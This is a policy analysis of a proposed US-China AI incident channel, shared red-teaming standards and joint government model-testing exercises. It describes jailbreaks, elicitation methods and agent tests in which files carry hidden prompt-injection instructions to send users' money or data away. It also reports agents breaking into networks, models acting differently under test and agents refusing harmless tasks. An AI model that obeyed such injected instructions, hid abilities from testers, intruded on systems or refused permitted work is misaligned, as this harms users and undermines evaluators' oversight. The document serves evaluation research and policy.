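If an American developer discovered in December that its agent was inside a Chinese electricity company's network, Washington would have no dedicated AI line for warning Beijing, as far as the public record shows. Bessent could phone He, the US embassy could deliver a note, or the Pentagon could request a call on the existing defence line. All these options existed before the September agreement, although Bessent and He might now recognise the problem sooner because they have discussed it.

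### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants to reduce the danger of accidents without slowing American companies. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay there. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump making the same point: "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent also blamed Chinese models for attacks that use AI, and argued that stronger American models were the best defence. But American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, and the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code. Chinese models may be behind other attacks, so Washington should expect to send alerts about American systems as well as receive them about Chinese ones.

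Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle the technology, VOA reported. Yet after Shenzhen he announced "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

These statements are compatible if Trump mainly objects to global institutions and expensive rules. A direct line between two governments is neither, so he can support the channel while rejecting a world AI agency. A common testing standard would be harder for him to accept if it let foreigners influence when American companies release their models.

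### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government speaks more favourably of global rules. Xi has urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. At the Shanghai conference in July, he called for a "symphony of global cooperation" and objected to "overstretching" national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). He was referring, among other things, to the kind of argument Washington uses to justify its technology restrictions.

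Premier Li Qiang has warned that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate them too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*. In May, Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on its first comprehensive AI law. Concern about losing control gives Chinese officials a reason to want warnings about escaped agents from any country.

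But supporters of control may still oppose a slowdown. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have called for the industry to pace its development of frontier models. *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026) reports that senior Chinese experts rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong that opened on 2 December.

Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal reported that he cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with steady innovation.

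Gao and Gong advise on policy but do not announce it, so their remarks are not a formal Chinese refusal. The remarks are still a good guide to what Beijing might accept. A country trying to catch up has reason to distrust a pause proposed by its rival's leading companies, even if those companies are sincere. A channel for reporting accidents avoids this disagreement because it leaves both countries free to keep developing AI.

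### The dispute over chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In November, the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they were ordering few while China built up its own chip industry. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also covered chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

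On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" recent American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*. An earlier China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (China Daily, 2026), accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports, but it favoured dialogue and asked Washington not to politicise technical questions.

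Washington sees no contradiction between competing with China and cooperating with it on AI incidents. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and the same argument applies to the incident channel. Two companies can compete for customers and still warn each other about a fire in a shared building, but the comparison holds only if neither side will use the warning to harm the other.

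Suppose Beijing told Washington that a Chinese developer had lost control of a powerful model. The Commerce Department could treat the message as proof that the developer was more advanced, or more careless, than it had thought, and cut off the developer's remaining access to American chips. After one such case, Chinese officials would have a strong reason to hide the next accident. A promise not to use alerts as grounds for trade restrictions would reduce this problem, but it would be hard to enforce because the department could cite other evidence for the same decision.

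The two governments also lack an obvious place to discuss chips. The Board of Trade, which they created in May to manage trade, seems to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and to leave out advanced semiconductors and AI, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Chinese negotiators may therefore raise chips in the AI dialogue, as they raised American restrictions in Geneva. If they made relief from export controls a condition for opening the channel, the talks could stall for years.

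The American side is also divided over chip restrictions. Bessent had spoken openly of his department's differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he played them down after Shenzhen. CAISI, the American body that tests advanced models, belongs to the Commerce Department, so Bessent would need Lutnick's cooperation to exchange testing practices with China, and probably to staff the incident channel with technical experts.

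### Is the channel only symbolic?

Several American experts expected little from the talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to cooperate. Even so, he thought a dialogue could build some confidence and help each government understand the risks.

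Before the Shenzhen meeting, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she did not expect a breakthrough in November, but that a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic first step was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. By these standards, November would have been a success if they had exchanged information about a few recent accidents, but there is no public sign that they did.

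The channel may be symbolic, since it gave the two presidents a friendly announcement without committing either to a duty that could embarrass him later. China also has a record of agreeing to lines of communication with the United States and then not answering them.

Defenders of the channel can reply that older hotlines also started with limited agreements. The 1963 memorandum between Washington and Moscow did not define an emergency, and the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 began with a much smaller role than the people who proposed them wanted. Both became useful as governments added better equipment and more duties.

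However, although the 1963 agreement had few rules on when to use the line, it specified the equipment in detail, and the line entered service about ten weeks after the two sides signed. By early December 2026, roughly ten weeks after the White House announced the AI channel, neither government had publicly named an operator or reported a test message. The delay doesn't prove that the channel has failed, since the US-China cybercrime hotline promised in September 2015 also didn't open until the following year. But officials have little to work from when an agreement specifies neither rules nor equipment.

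Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its durability would depend on how well the two governments protected sensitive information. A single leak could lead both governments to send only messages that would do no harm if made public.

Gong Ke suggested that the two countries start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident, deciding which incidents they must report and putting the mechanism into practice. He also called for mandatory incident reporting, which is close to Triolo's view that each government must first require reports from its own companies. Gong, an adviser in Beijing, and Triolo, a consultant in Washington, recommend nearly the same steps, which suggests that the obstacle is more political than technical.

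Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

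## What a shared red-teaming standard would specify

Abiri explains in Caixin that he turns to developers' duties because an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. A red-teaming standard would define the testing part of those duties.

A shared red-teaming standard would specify which harms testers look for, how hard they try, and what counts as a pass. If it left any of these open, an American team and a Chinese team could test the same new chatbot shortly before its release, each honestly following its own habits, and reach opposite verdicts.

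### The harms and the version of the model

The two teams may be looking for different dangers. In the United States, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, according to a NIST overview (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also makes developers assess harmful manipulation and the risk of losing control of a model, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. A chatbot that is good at persuading lonely people to hand over their savings could pass a test based on the American list and fail one based on the European list.

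Each item on the list also needs a definition. "Help with a biological weapon" could mean correct answers to textbook questions, or advice that lets a beginner rescue a failed experiment. If the chatbot can do the first but not the second, the verdict depends on which one the team meant. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to write down exactly what they are measuring and leaving out before they start. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, but not China.

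The teams could also test different versions of the chatbot. Suppose the American team tests the public version, whose filters block dangerous requests, and gets nothing harmful out of it, while the Chinese team tests a version without the filters and gets usable instructions for an attack on a water plant. The Americans would correctly conclude that the product is hard to misuse, and the Chinese would correctly conclude that the underlying model is dangerous. The second finding matters more if someone might steal the model's weights or the company plans to publish them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the filters.

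A standard should therefore require both tests. The International Network asks evaluators only to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. The European code is more demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it requires that outside evaluators have access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, the model's internal calculations and the reasoning it writes out before answering. A developer may skip outside evaluation only if it has shown that its model is comparably safe to another, or has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

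Cloud companies sometimes run the same model with a shorter working memory or less precise numbers, and a team that tests it there may miss an ability it has elsewhere. So the standard has to identify the exact version of the model, the company running it and the settings.

### Skill, time and effort

Red-teamers need subject expertise because dangerous answers do not always look dangerous. A virologist may notice that a vague reply contains the one detail a beginner would lack, while a team of programmers rates the same reply harmless. The European code calls for evaluators with relevant academic or professional expertise. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), which companies are free to copy, has separate sections on qualified teams and adequate resources, since experts also need time and computing power to find problems.

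Outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. If a determined tester needs 12 days to find a way around the safeguards, a team given one week will pass a model that a team given four weeks would fail. The standard could set a minimum number of hours of testing. Five people working for four weeks put in about 800 hours, while two people working for one week put in 80. The standard would also need to specify the testers' expertise, because novices may find fewer flaws in 800 hours than experienced red-teamers find in 80.

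Some of the largest differences in results come from elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose the Chinese team types 20 hacking tasks into the plain chatbot, which completes two, and reports that the model is weak at hacking. The American team connects the same model to a command line and a search tool and lets it work ten times longer on each task. It completes 11, and the team reports that it is fairly good at hacking.

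Under the European code, developers must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match them to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This is sensible because a model that might attract state hackers needs a harder test than one that could attract only vandals. But testers still have to judge what those hackers could do.

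Requiring both teams to use identical prompts can mislead, because a prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on another and make it look safe. The International Network therefore wants the same scoring for every model but lets testers adapt their prompts when measuring the most a model can do. A common standard based on this approach would set how much effort testers put in and let them choose the wording of their prompts.

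Too much effort on the same tasks can also exaggerate a danger. A team that rewrites its prompt until the model solves 20 particular tasks may have found a prompt that works only on those 20. Testers usually avoid this by holding some tasks back. Out of 100 tasks, they might explore with three, adjust their methods on 72 and use the other 25 once, for the final score. The International Network describes failure to separate the tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

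### Scoring the answers

Even if both teams collect the same answers, they can score them differently. Suppose the chatbot has a 30% chance of completing each hacking task on any one attempt. A team that allows a single attempt will report a score of about 30%. A team that allows five, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report about 83%, because the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If both governments treat 50% as the danger line, the chatbot passes in one country and fails in the other. The second method, which testers call "pass@5", is the better choice when an attacker could retry easily without anyone noticing.

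Someone also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. People cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a chatbot that gives 300 harmless answers will appear to have failed about three times. A judge that is too lenient will clear a harmful recipe because it lacks one step that the attacker could look up. The International Network recommends checking the judge against human ratings of a representative sample. A shared standard would also need a scoring guide with examples, including some of answers that are only partly useful to a criminal.

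Models can inflate their scores by finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the test. Unless a team reads the transcripts and discards these results, it will report an ability the model may not have.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

In much red teaming, testers try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. If each try independently has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 300 tries, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

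A team that makes 300 tries without a success can say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of tries when all of them fail. The limit is roughly 10% after 30 failed tries and 0.1% after 3,000, but it never reaches zero.

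If each attack on a model has a 1% chance of success, a team that makes 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one success and a 37% chance of none. If an American and a Chinese team each made 100 tries, using the same method on the same model, there would be a 46% chance that only one of them found a successful attack, even if neither made a mistake. If a standard required "no successful attacks" without specifying the number of tries, whether such a model passed would depend largely on chance.

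Requiring more tries solves this problem, but a rule that allows no successes also fails many good models. The table shows how often a model would pass each of three tests.

| True success rate of attacks | 100 tries, none may succeed | 300 tries, none may succeed | 1,000 tries, up to four may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | More than 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 3% |
| 3% | 5% | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |

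The longest test best distinguishes a model with a 0.1% success rate from one with a 1% rate. It also removes the temptation to stop testing early, since one success no longer decides the result. But it may be hard to defend in public, because a minister would have to explain why a model that gave dangerous help four times had passed.

### Choosing the pass mark

The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on the harm they could cause. If a million people tried to make a chatbot insult them and 1% succeeded, 10,000 people would receive insults they had requested, which would do little harm. If they were seeking a working biological weapon, even one success could be too many. To show that the success rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes, which would require automated attacks.

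Chinese rules for public chatbots, published in 2024, set a numerical pass mark. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, on subjects such as subversion and terrorism. It must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer 15 out of 300 and still pass. A model that answered 3% of such questions would pass about 98% of the time. That pass mark may be tolerable for offensive text, but it would be useless for limiting help with weapons.

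The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the European code that covers the most capable models, sets no common numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Each developer writes and justifies its own criteria. Two companies could therefore get identical results, and one could release its model while the other kept working on its safeguards. The code lets officials question a developer's reasoning, which a number alone would not, but a foreign government still wouldn't know what a pass means.

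Tests of ability need a different pass mark, because they may not include any request the model should refuse. One option is to compare how well people perform a task when they use the model with how well others perform it with only a search engine. Governments would have to agree on how large a difference is acceptable and which people to compare, because a model that helps a trained chemist only a little might help a student a great deal.

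### Attackers who learn

All these calculations assume that the tries are independent, but real attacks are not. Suppose testers know 100 ways of disguising a request, of which one works every time and the others never work. The overall success rate is 1%. If the testers pick three disguises and use each 100 times, they have a 97% chance of missing the one that works. They would be overconfident if they applied the rule of three to all 300 tries, because in effect they have made only three.

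Attackers also learn from failure. A refusal may reveal which word triggered the filter, and a partial answer shows which approach to pursue. Suppose an attacker's first try has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises the next try's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 50 tries is then 73%, compared with 5% if the attacker learned nothing.

An attacker who succeeds can publish the method. Others can then copy an attack that works nearly every time, instead of starting again from a 1% success rate. An average over thousands of random tries is a poor measure of this danger.

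A standard could require testers to adapt too, by following up partial successes and using many different kinds of attack. They would report how many kinds they used as well as how many tries they made. The pass mark could then be based on effort. A model might fail, for example, if a team of specialists found a repeatable way around its safeguards within 200 hours. This comes closer to measuring how hard the model is to misuse, which is what governments care about. But the result depends heavily on the team, so a careful standard would use several teams that do not share notes.

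### What goes into the report

Suppose both teams try 12 set-ups and the model behaves badly in one. The American team reports the average result and calls the model safe, while the Chinese team reports the worst result and calls it dangerous. According to the International Network, averages are suited to measuring typical performance and worst cases to assessing risk, so a standard for dangerous abilities should require teams to report the worst case.

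Officials also need to know how hard a team tried. If a team reports no successful attacks after 50 tries, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, compared with only 0.1% after 3,000 tries. A useful summary would give the version tested, the safeguards in place, the testers' skills and hours, the number and kinds of attack, the successes and the remaining uncertainty. Testers can make the summary more credible by writing their plan and a draft of the report before they receive the model, which the International Network considers good practice. They should also keep full logs, including those of the AI judge, so that another team can check the scoring.

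The hardest question is who may read all this. Under the European code, developers report to the EU's AI Office, which must keep the information confidential, so a government outside the EU has no right to see it. A shared standard could give the public the verdict and a short summary, and give other governments the method, the numbers and the uncertainty. The transcripts of successful attacks would stay with the developer and its own authorities. Foreign governments could then judge how good a test was without learning how to repeat the attacks, although they would have to trust that the transcripts exist.

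### Four depths of agreement

Even without a complete standard, governments could at least agree on a vocabulary, so that "red teaming", "safeguards off" and "successful attack" mean the same thing in Washington and Beijing. Nobody would have to do any extra testing, and officials could understand each other's reports.

With a common method, the two teams would also use the same version of the model, comparable effort and the same scoring. Their results should then agree, apart from chance variation. The governments could still draw different conclusions, since one might accept a 1% attack success rate that the other found intolerable.

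A common pass mark would remove that freedom. A model that failed in one country would fail in all of them, and a government that let it be released anyway would break the agreement. That would come close to the limit on capability that neither the United States nor China seems ready to accept.

Mutual acceptance means that one country relies on tests done in another without repeating them. This saves developers time and money but requires trust in the other country's laboratories. Countries can accept each other's tests and still set different pass marks. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed guidelines and good laboratory practice, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Similarly, China could accept an American team's test results for a model and still forbid the model.

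Accepting someone else's data requires confidence that the laboratory followed the method, and work to establish that confidence for AI is at an early stage. ISO's list of new projects (2026) includes an April proposal for a framework that would describe AI systems as objects of "conformity assessment", the formal process of showing that something meets a standard.

### The texts available in late 2026

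The document whose title comes closest to a shared red-teaming standard is still unfinished. It is part of a series on testing AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish voluntary technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to give guidance on red teaming any kind of AI system, from planning an exercise to documenting the findings. The project began in April 2025, and in late August 2026 the German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. More general parts of the series are further ahead, including an overview that ISO/IEC (2025) has already published.

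In April 2026, Singapore proposed adding *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* to the ISO/IEC series. Part 8 covers systems that answer written prompts with text and, unlike Part 7, is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance. By June a working group had written a draft. The proposal went to a meeting of more than 35 national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO and the IEC are therefore among the few places where American and Chinese experts can already work on the same testing standard.

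American guidance has so far focused on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can score. In January 2026 CAISI released draft voluntary guidelines for comment, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI expects to write more guidelines for other kinds of tests. The international network's July 2026 document builds on this draft and also leaves out red teaming.

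The European code has the most legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong reason to sign because regulators will presume that those who follow the code comply with the EU AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called it a possible "starting point for global standards" and assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet its strictest duties.

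The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published papers that define red teaming and recommend ways to evaluate frontier models. The papers draw on practical experience because companies wrote them for their own use, but they are not binding.

A national standards committee issued China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Its list of AI dangers includes cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons, so it overlaps considerably with the European list. The framework is mainly a catalogue of risks and safeguards, and it does not specify how many hours testers must work or how they should score a frontier model. The precise numbers are in the separate rules for chatbots.

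| Text | Covers | Status in late 2026 | What it could make common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 7, ISO/IEC | Red teaming of all AI systems | In preparation | Vocabulary and method |
| Part 8, ISO/IEC | Tests of text-based generative AI, including red teaming | Working-group draft | Vocabulary and method |
| Benchmark guidance, NIST | Automated benchmarks | Public draft of January 2026 | Method |
| Best practice, International Network | Automated evaluations, without red teaming | Published in July 2026; voluntary | Method among ten members |
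| Safety chapter of the EU code, European Commission | Risks from the most capable models | In use; signing is voluntary | Method; developers set their own pass marks |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | Red teaming and evaluation of frontier models | Published; advisory | Vocabulary and method among companies |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | AI risks and safeguards | Revised in 2025; advisory | Vocabulary |
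| China's chatbot rules | Forbidden content | In use | Method and pass mark within China |

None of these texts sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities that applies in more than one country, and none requires governments to accept test results from abroad. But their lists of dangers are similar enough that a common vocabulary is realistic.

### Is it too early for a standard?

Some specialists think formal standards should wait. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop for more than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries. According to the workshop summary, formal testing standards "may be premature at this stage" because researchers are still working out what the risks are and how to measure them, and letting different approaches develop should teach them more. The organisers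 did not say who held this view and noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the whole summary.

The argument is persuasive because a standard can keep a bad method in use. If governments had agreed on a list of 500 forbidden questions in 2024, developers could have trained their models to refuse exactly those questions. Models that passed might have been no less likely to answer a reworded question or, when acting as agents, to cause damage nobody asked for. A pass on an outdated test may also persuade people to stop looking for problems that a failure would have prompted them to investigate.

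More recent evidence gives the sceptics some support. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, an account of a conference in Washington in March 2026, reports that evaluations and standards were not keeping pace with what policymakers asked of them. NIST wrote in January that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge".

The workshop saw promise in assessment suites that countries would develop together and publish, and some participants wanted coordinated red-team exercises. Shared suites would let teams compare results without making any method compulsory. But a model that has seen the published questions in training can score well without being any safer. Testers can avoid this by keeping some questions secret. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text,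 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Rival governments would find secret questions harder to share, since each would have to trust the other not to pass them to its own companies.

Supporters of early standards can reply that a standard doesn't have to fix the tests. It could require testers to report their hours, methods, number of tries and uncertainty, and leave them free to invent better attacks. Testers learn little from varied methods if every team describes its work differently, so common reporting would help the experiments that the workshop wanted to protect. Governments can also plan to revise the standard. The European safety chapter recommends a review at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

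Waiting has drawbacks too, because companies release models whether or not the science of testing is ready. Singapore evidently thought it was time to act when it proposed Part 8, sixteen months after the workshop its own foundation helped organise.

The case for waiting is strongest for a common pass mark, because nobody has shown which test score corresponds to an acceptable risk of a biological attack, and a number chosen now would mostly reflect what current models can achieve. The case is weak for a common vocabulary and common reports, which don't require that knowledge, and moderate for a common method. By July 2026, ten governments and institutions had agreed on advice for automated evaluations but left red teaming for possible future work.

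## Joint testing by governments so far

Those ten governments and institutions belong to a network that has tried testing models together. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the website of Britain's institute (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that, around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted a longer name without the word "safety" and Britain became coordinator.

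*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) counts three published exercises, none newer than July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test, otherwise English | School maths, reading comprehension and general knowledge | United States, Britain and Singapore |
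| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking; hacking tasks | Singapore; Britain for hacking |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for hacking | 9 | 156 tasks for AI agents per language; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

### One model, three scores

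In the first exercise, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same school maths problems. Each institute first showed the model eight worked examples, and two institutes used the same eight. Singapore's institute measured 89.9% correct answers and the American institute 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

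The teams then exchanged code and read each other's transcripts. They found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8%. With a 95% pass mark, the model would have failed in Singapore before the correction and in Britain even after it.

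The teams deliberately used different prompts for the reading test, which includes questions that the text cannot answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 82.7 in the American test, on a 100-point scale that penalises both wrong and missing answers.

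Sharing code fixed the gap in maths scores because a technical mismatch had caused it. It could not have fixed the gap in reading scores, because all three teams had done what they intended. Getting similar results on such tests would require teams to agree on how much effort to put into prompts. The institutes knew the tests were easy and unrelated to weapons or hacking, but their aim was to practise working together. The size of the gaps is therefore weak evidence of how far teams would differ when testing for a dangerous ability.

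### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested whether two open models would respond safely. Singapore ran the models and an AI judge scored the answers. People who spoke each language then checked the scores (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

The human checkers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and 14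 points below for the other.

The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. If people would accept 70 out of 100 answers and the judge wrongly accepted another 19, the model would score 89% instead of 70%.

The judge's most common error was accepting a harmful answer because it began with a warning. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and advised talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human checker thought so much detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

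Translation caused problems that better software alone would not solve. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, so some prompts meant to show misuse no longer made sense. One involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which was already out of copyright in Canada. Machine translation also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

The comparison between languages still has some value despite these problems. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the model had actually answered differently in more than 80% of cases. But most results came from a single run, and few people checked each language.

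Britain led a separate strand on hacking and ran 40 tasks and a French set of 13,000 prompts, ten times each. Because the institutes had agreed on prompts and software beforehand, they had much less work reconciling results than in the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, warns against treating any of the results as a sign that a model is unsafe or ready for release.

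### Agents are harder to test

The third exercise tested agents, which can do harm directly instead of just describing it. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets that the agent was asked to post. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not actually send any money or data.

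*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

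An agent could fail a task by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for reasons such as refusal or trouble with the tools. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate for all the tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's institute found that agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, a change that a government would miss if it tested such a model only once.

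The participating institutes did not always report the same figures. For one model's pass rate in English, Canada's chapter gives 57.1% and France's gives 60%, perhaps because the two institutes handled unscorable answers differently. The AI judges did worse than in the second exercise and disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

In the hacking strand, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 40 professional-level challenges and 79 easier ones. The models solved about 8% and 10% of the professional-level challenges, and 57% and 68% of the easier ones. The choice of challenges mattered far more than any setting the teams varied. For example, doubling the text a model could process on each challenge, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference.

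The number of attempts mattered more. On about half of the easier challenges, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so its score would depend heavily on how many attempts the rules allowed.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. A search of the records found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one challenge gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The scores therefore probably understated the models' skill, and underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it.

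The written report's detailed results show that "Model E" got worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. Its summary wrongly attributes the decline to "Model F". An official who read only the summary could choose the wrong settings for both models.

### Who runs the models

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Public documents do not show whether either country wanted to, and Canada's case suggests that a lack of money is not the only explanation.

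Having one institute run most of the tests is efficient and avoids the mismatches of the pilot, but it makes mistakes harder to find. The teams noticed the fault in the maths test only because three of them had run it and got different scores. Australia and Japan repeated some of the language tests in the second exercise, and France and Korea tried variations in the third, but most members relied on Singapore's runs. A fault in Singapore's software could have affected the results in every language without causing any disagreement between scores.

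The division of work also affected scoring quality. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could check the Kiswahili answers but had not chosen the judges. India, where most Hindi and Telugu speakers live, is not in the network.

The United States helped lead the first exercise and helped analyse the hacking results in the second. It did not take part in the third, although the testers used an American version of the harder hacking challenges. CAISI, the American institute, hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to the guidance that followed. It also said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST 2026). Other members no doubt pursue their own interests too, but Beijing is unlikely to regard a network used this way as neutral.

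### Testing before release

The first two exercises used models that anyone could already download. For British and American testing in late 2024, developers gave the two governments' institutes access to models before release.

In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published results from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its skills in biology, hacking and software, as well as its safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". In December, they published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Engineers, scientists and other specialists carried it out during a limited period of access, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

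Separate tests cover more possible dangers, since one team may look for something the other has overlooked. But they do not show whether the teams would agree. A third government without access to the model would also have to take both results on trust.

These evaluations still serve the purpose of a red-teaming standard better than the network's exercises do, because a developer could fix a problem before the public used the model. But they depended on companies' willingness to give access and on close relations between two allies, and neither condition exists between Washington and Beijing.

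### Testing a rival's models alone

A government can test a foreign model without anyone's cooperation if the developer has published its weights. CAISI did this in 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, on hacking, software development, maths, natural sciences and abstract reasoning.

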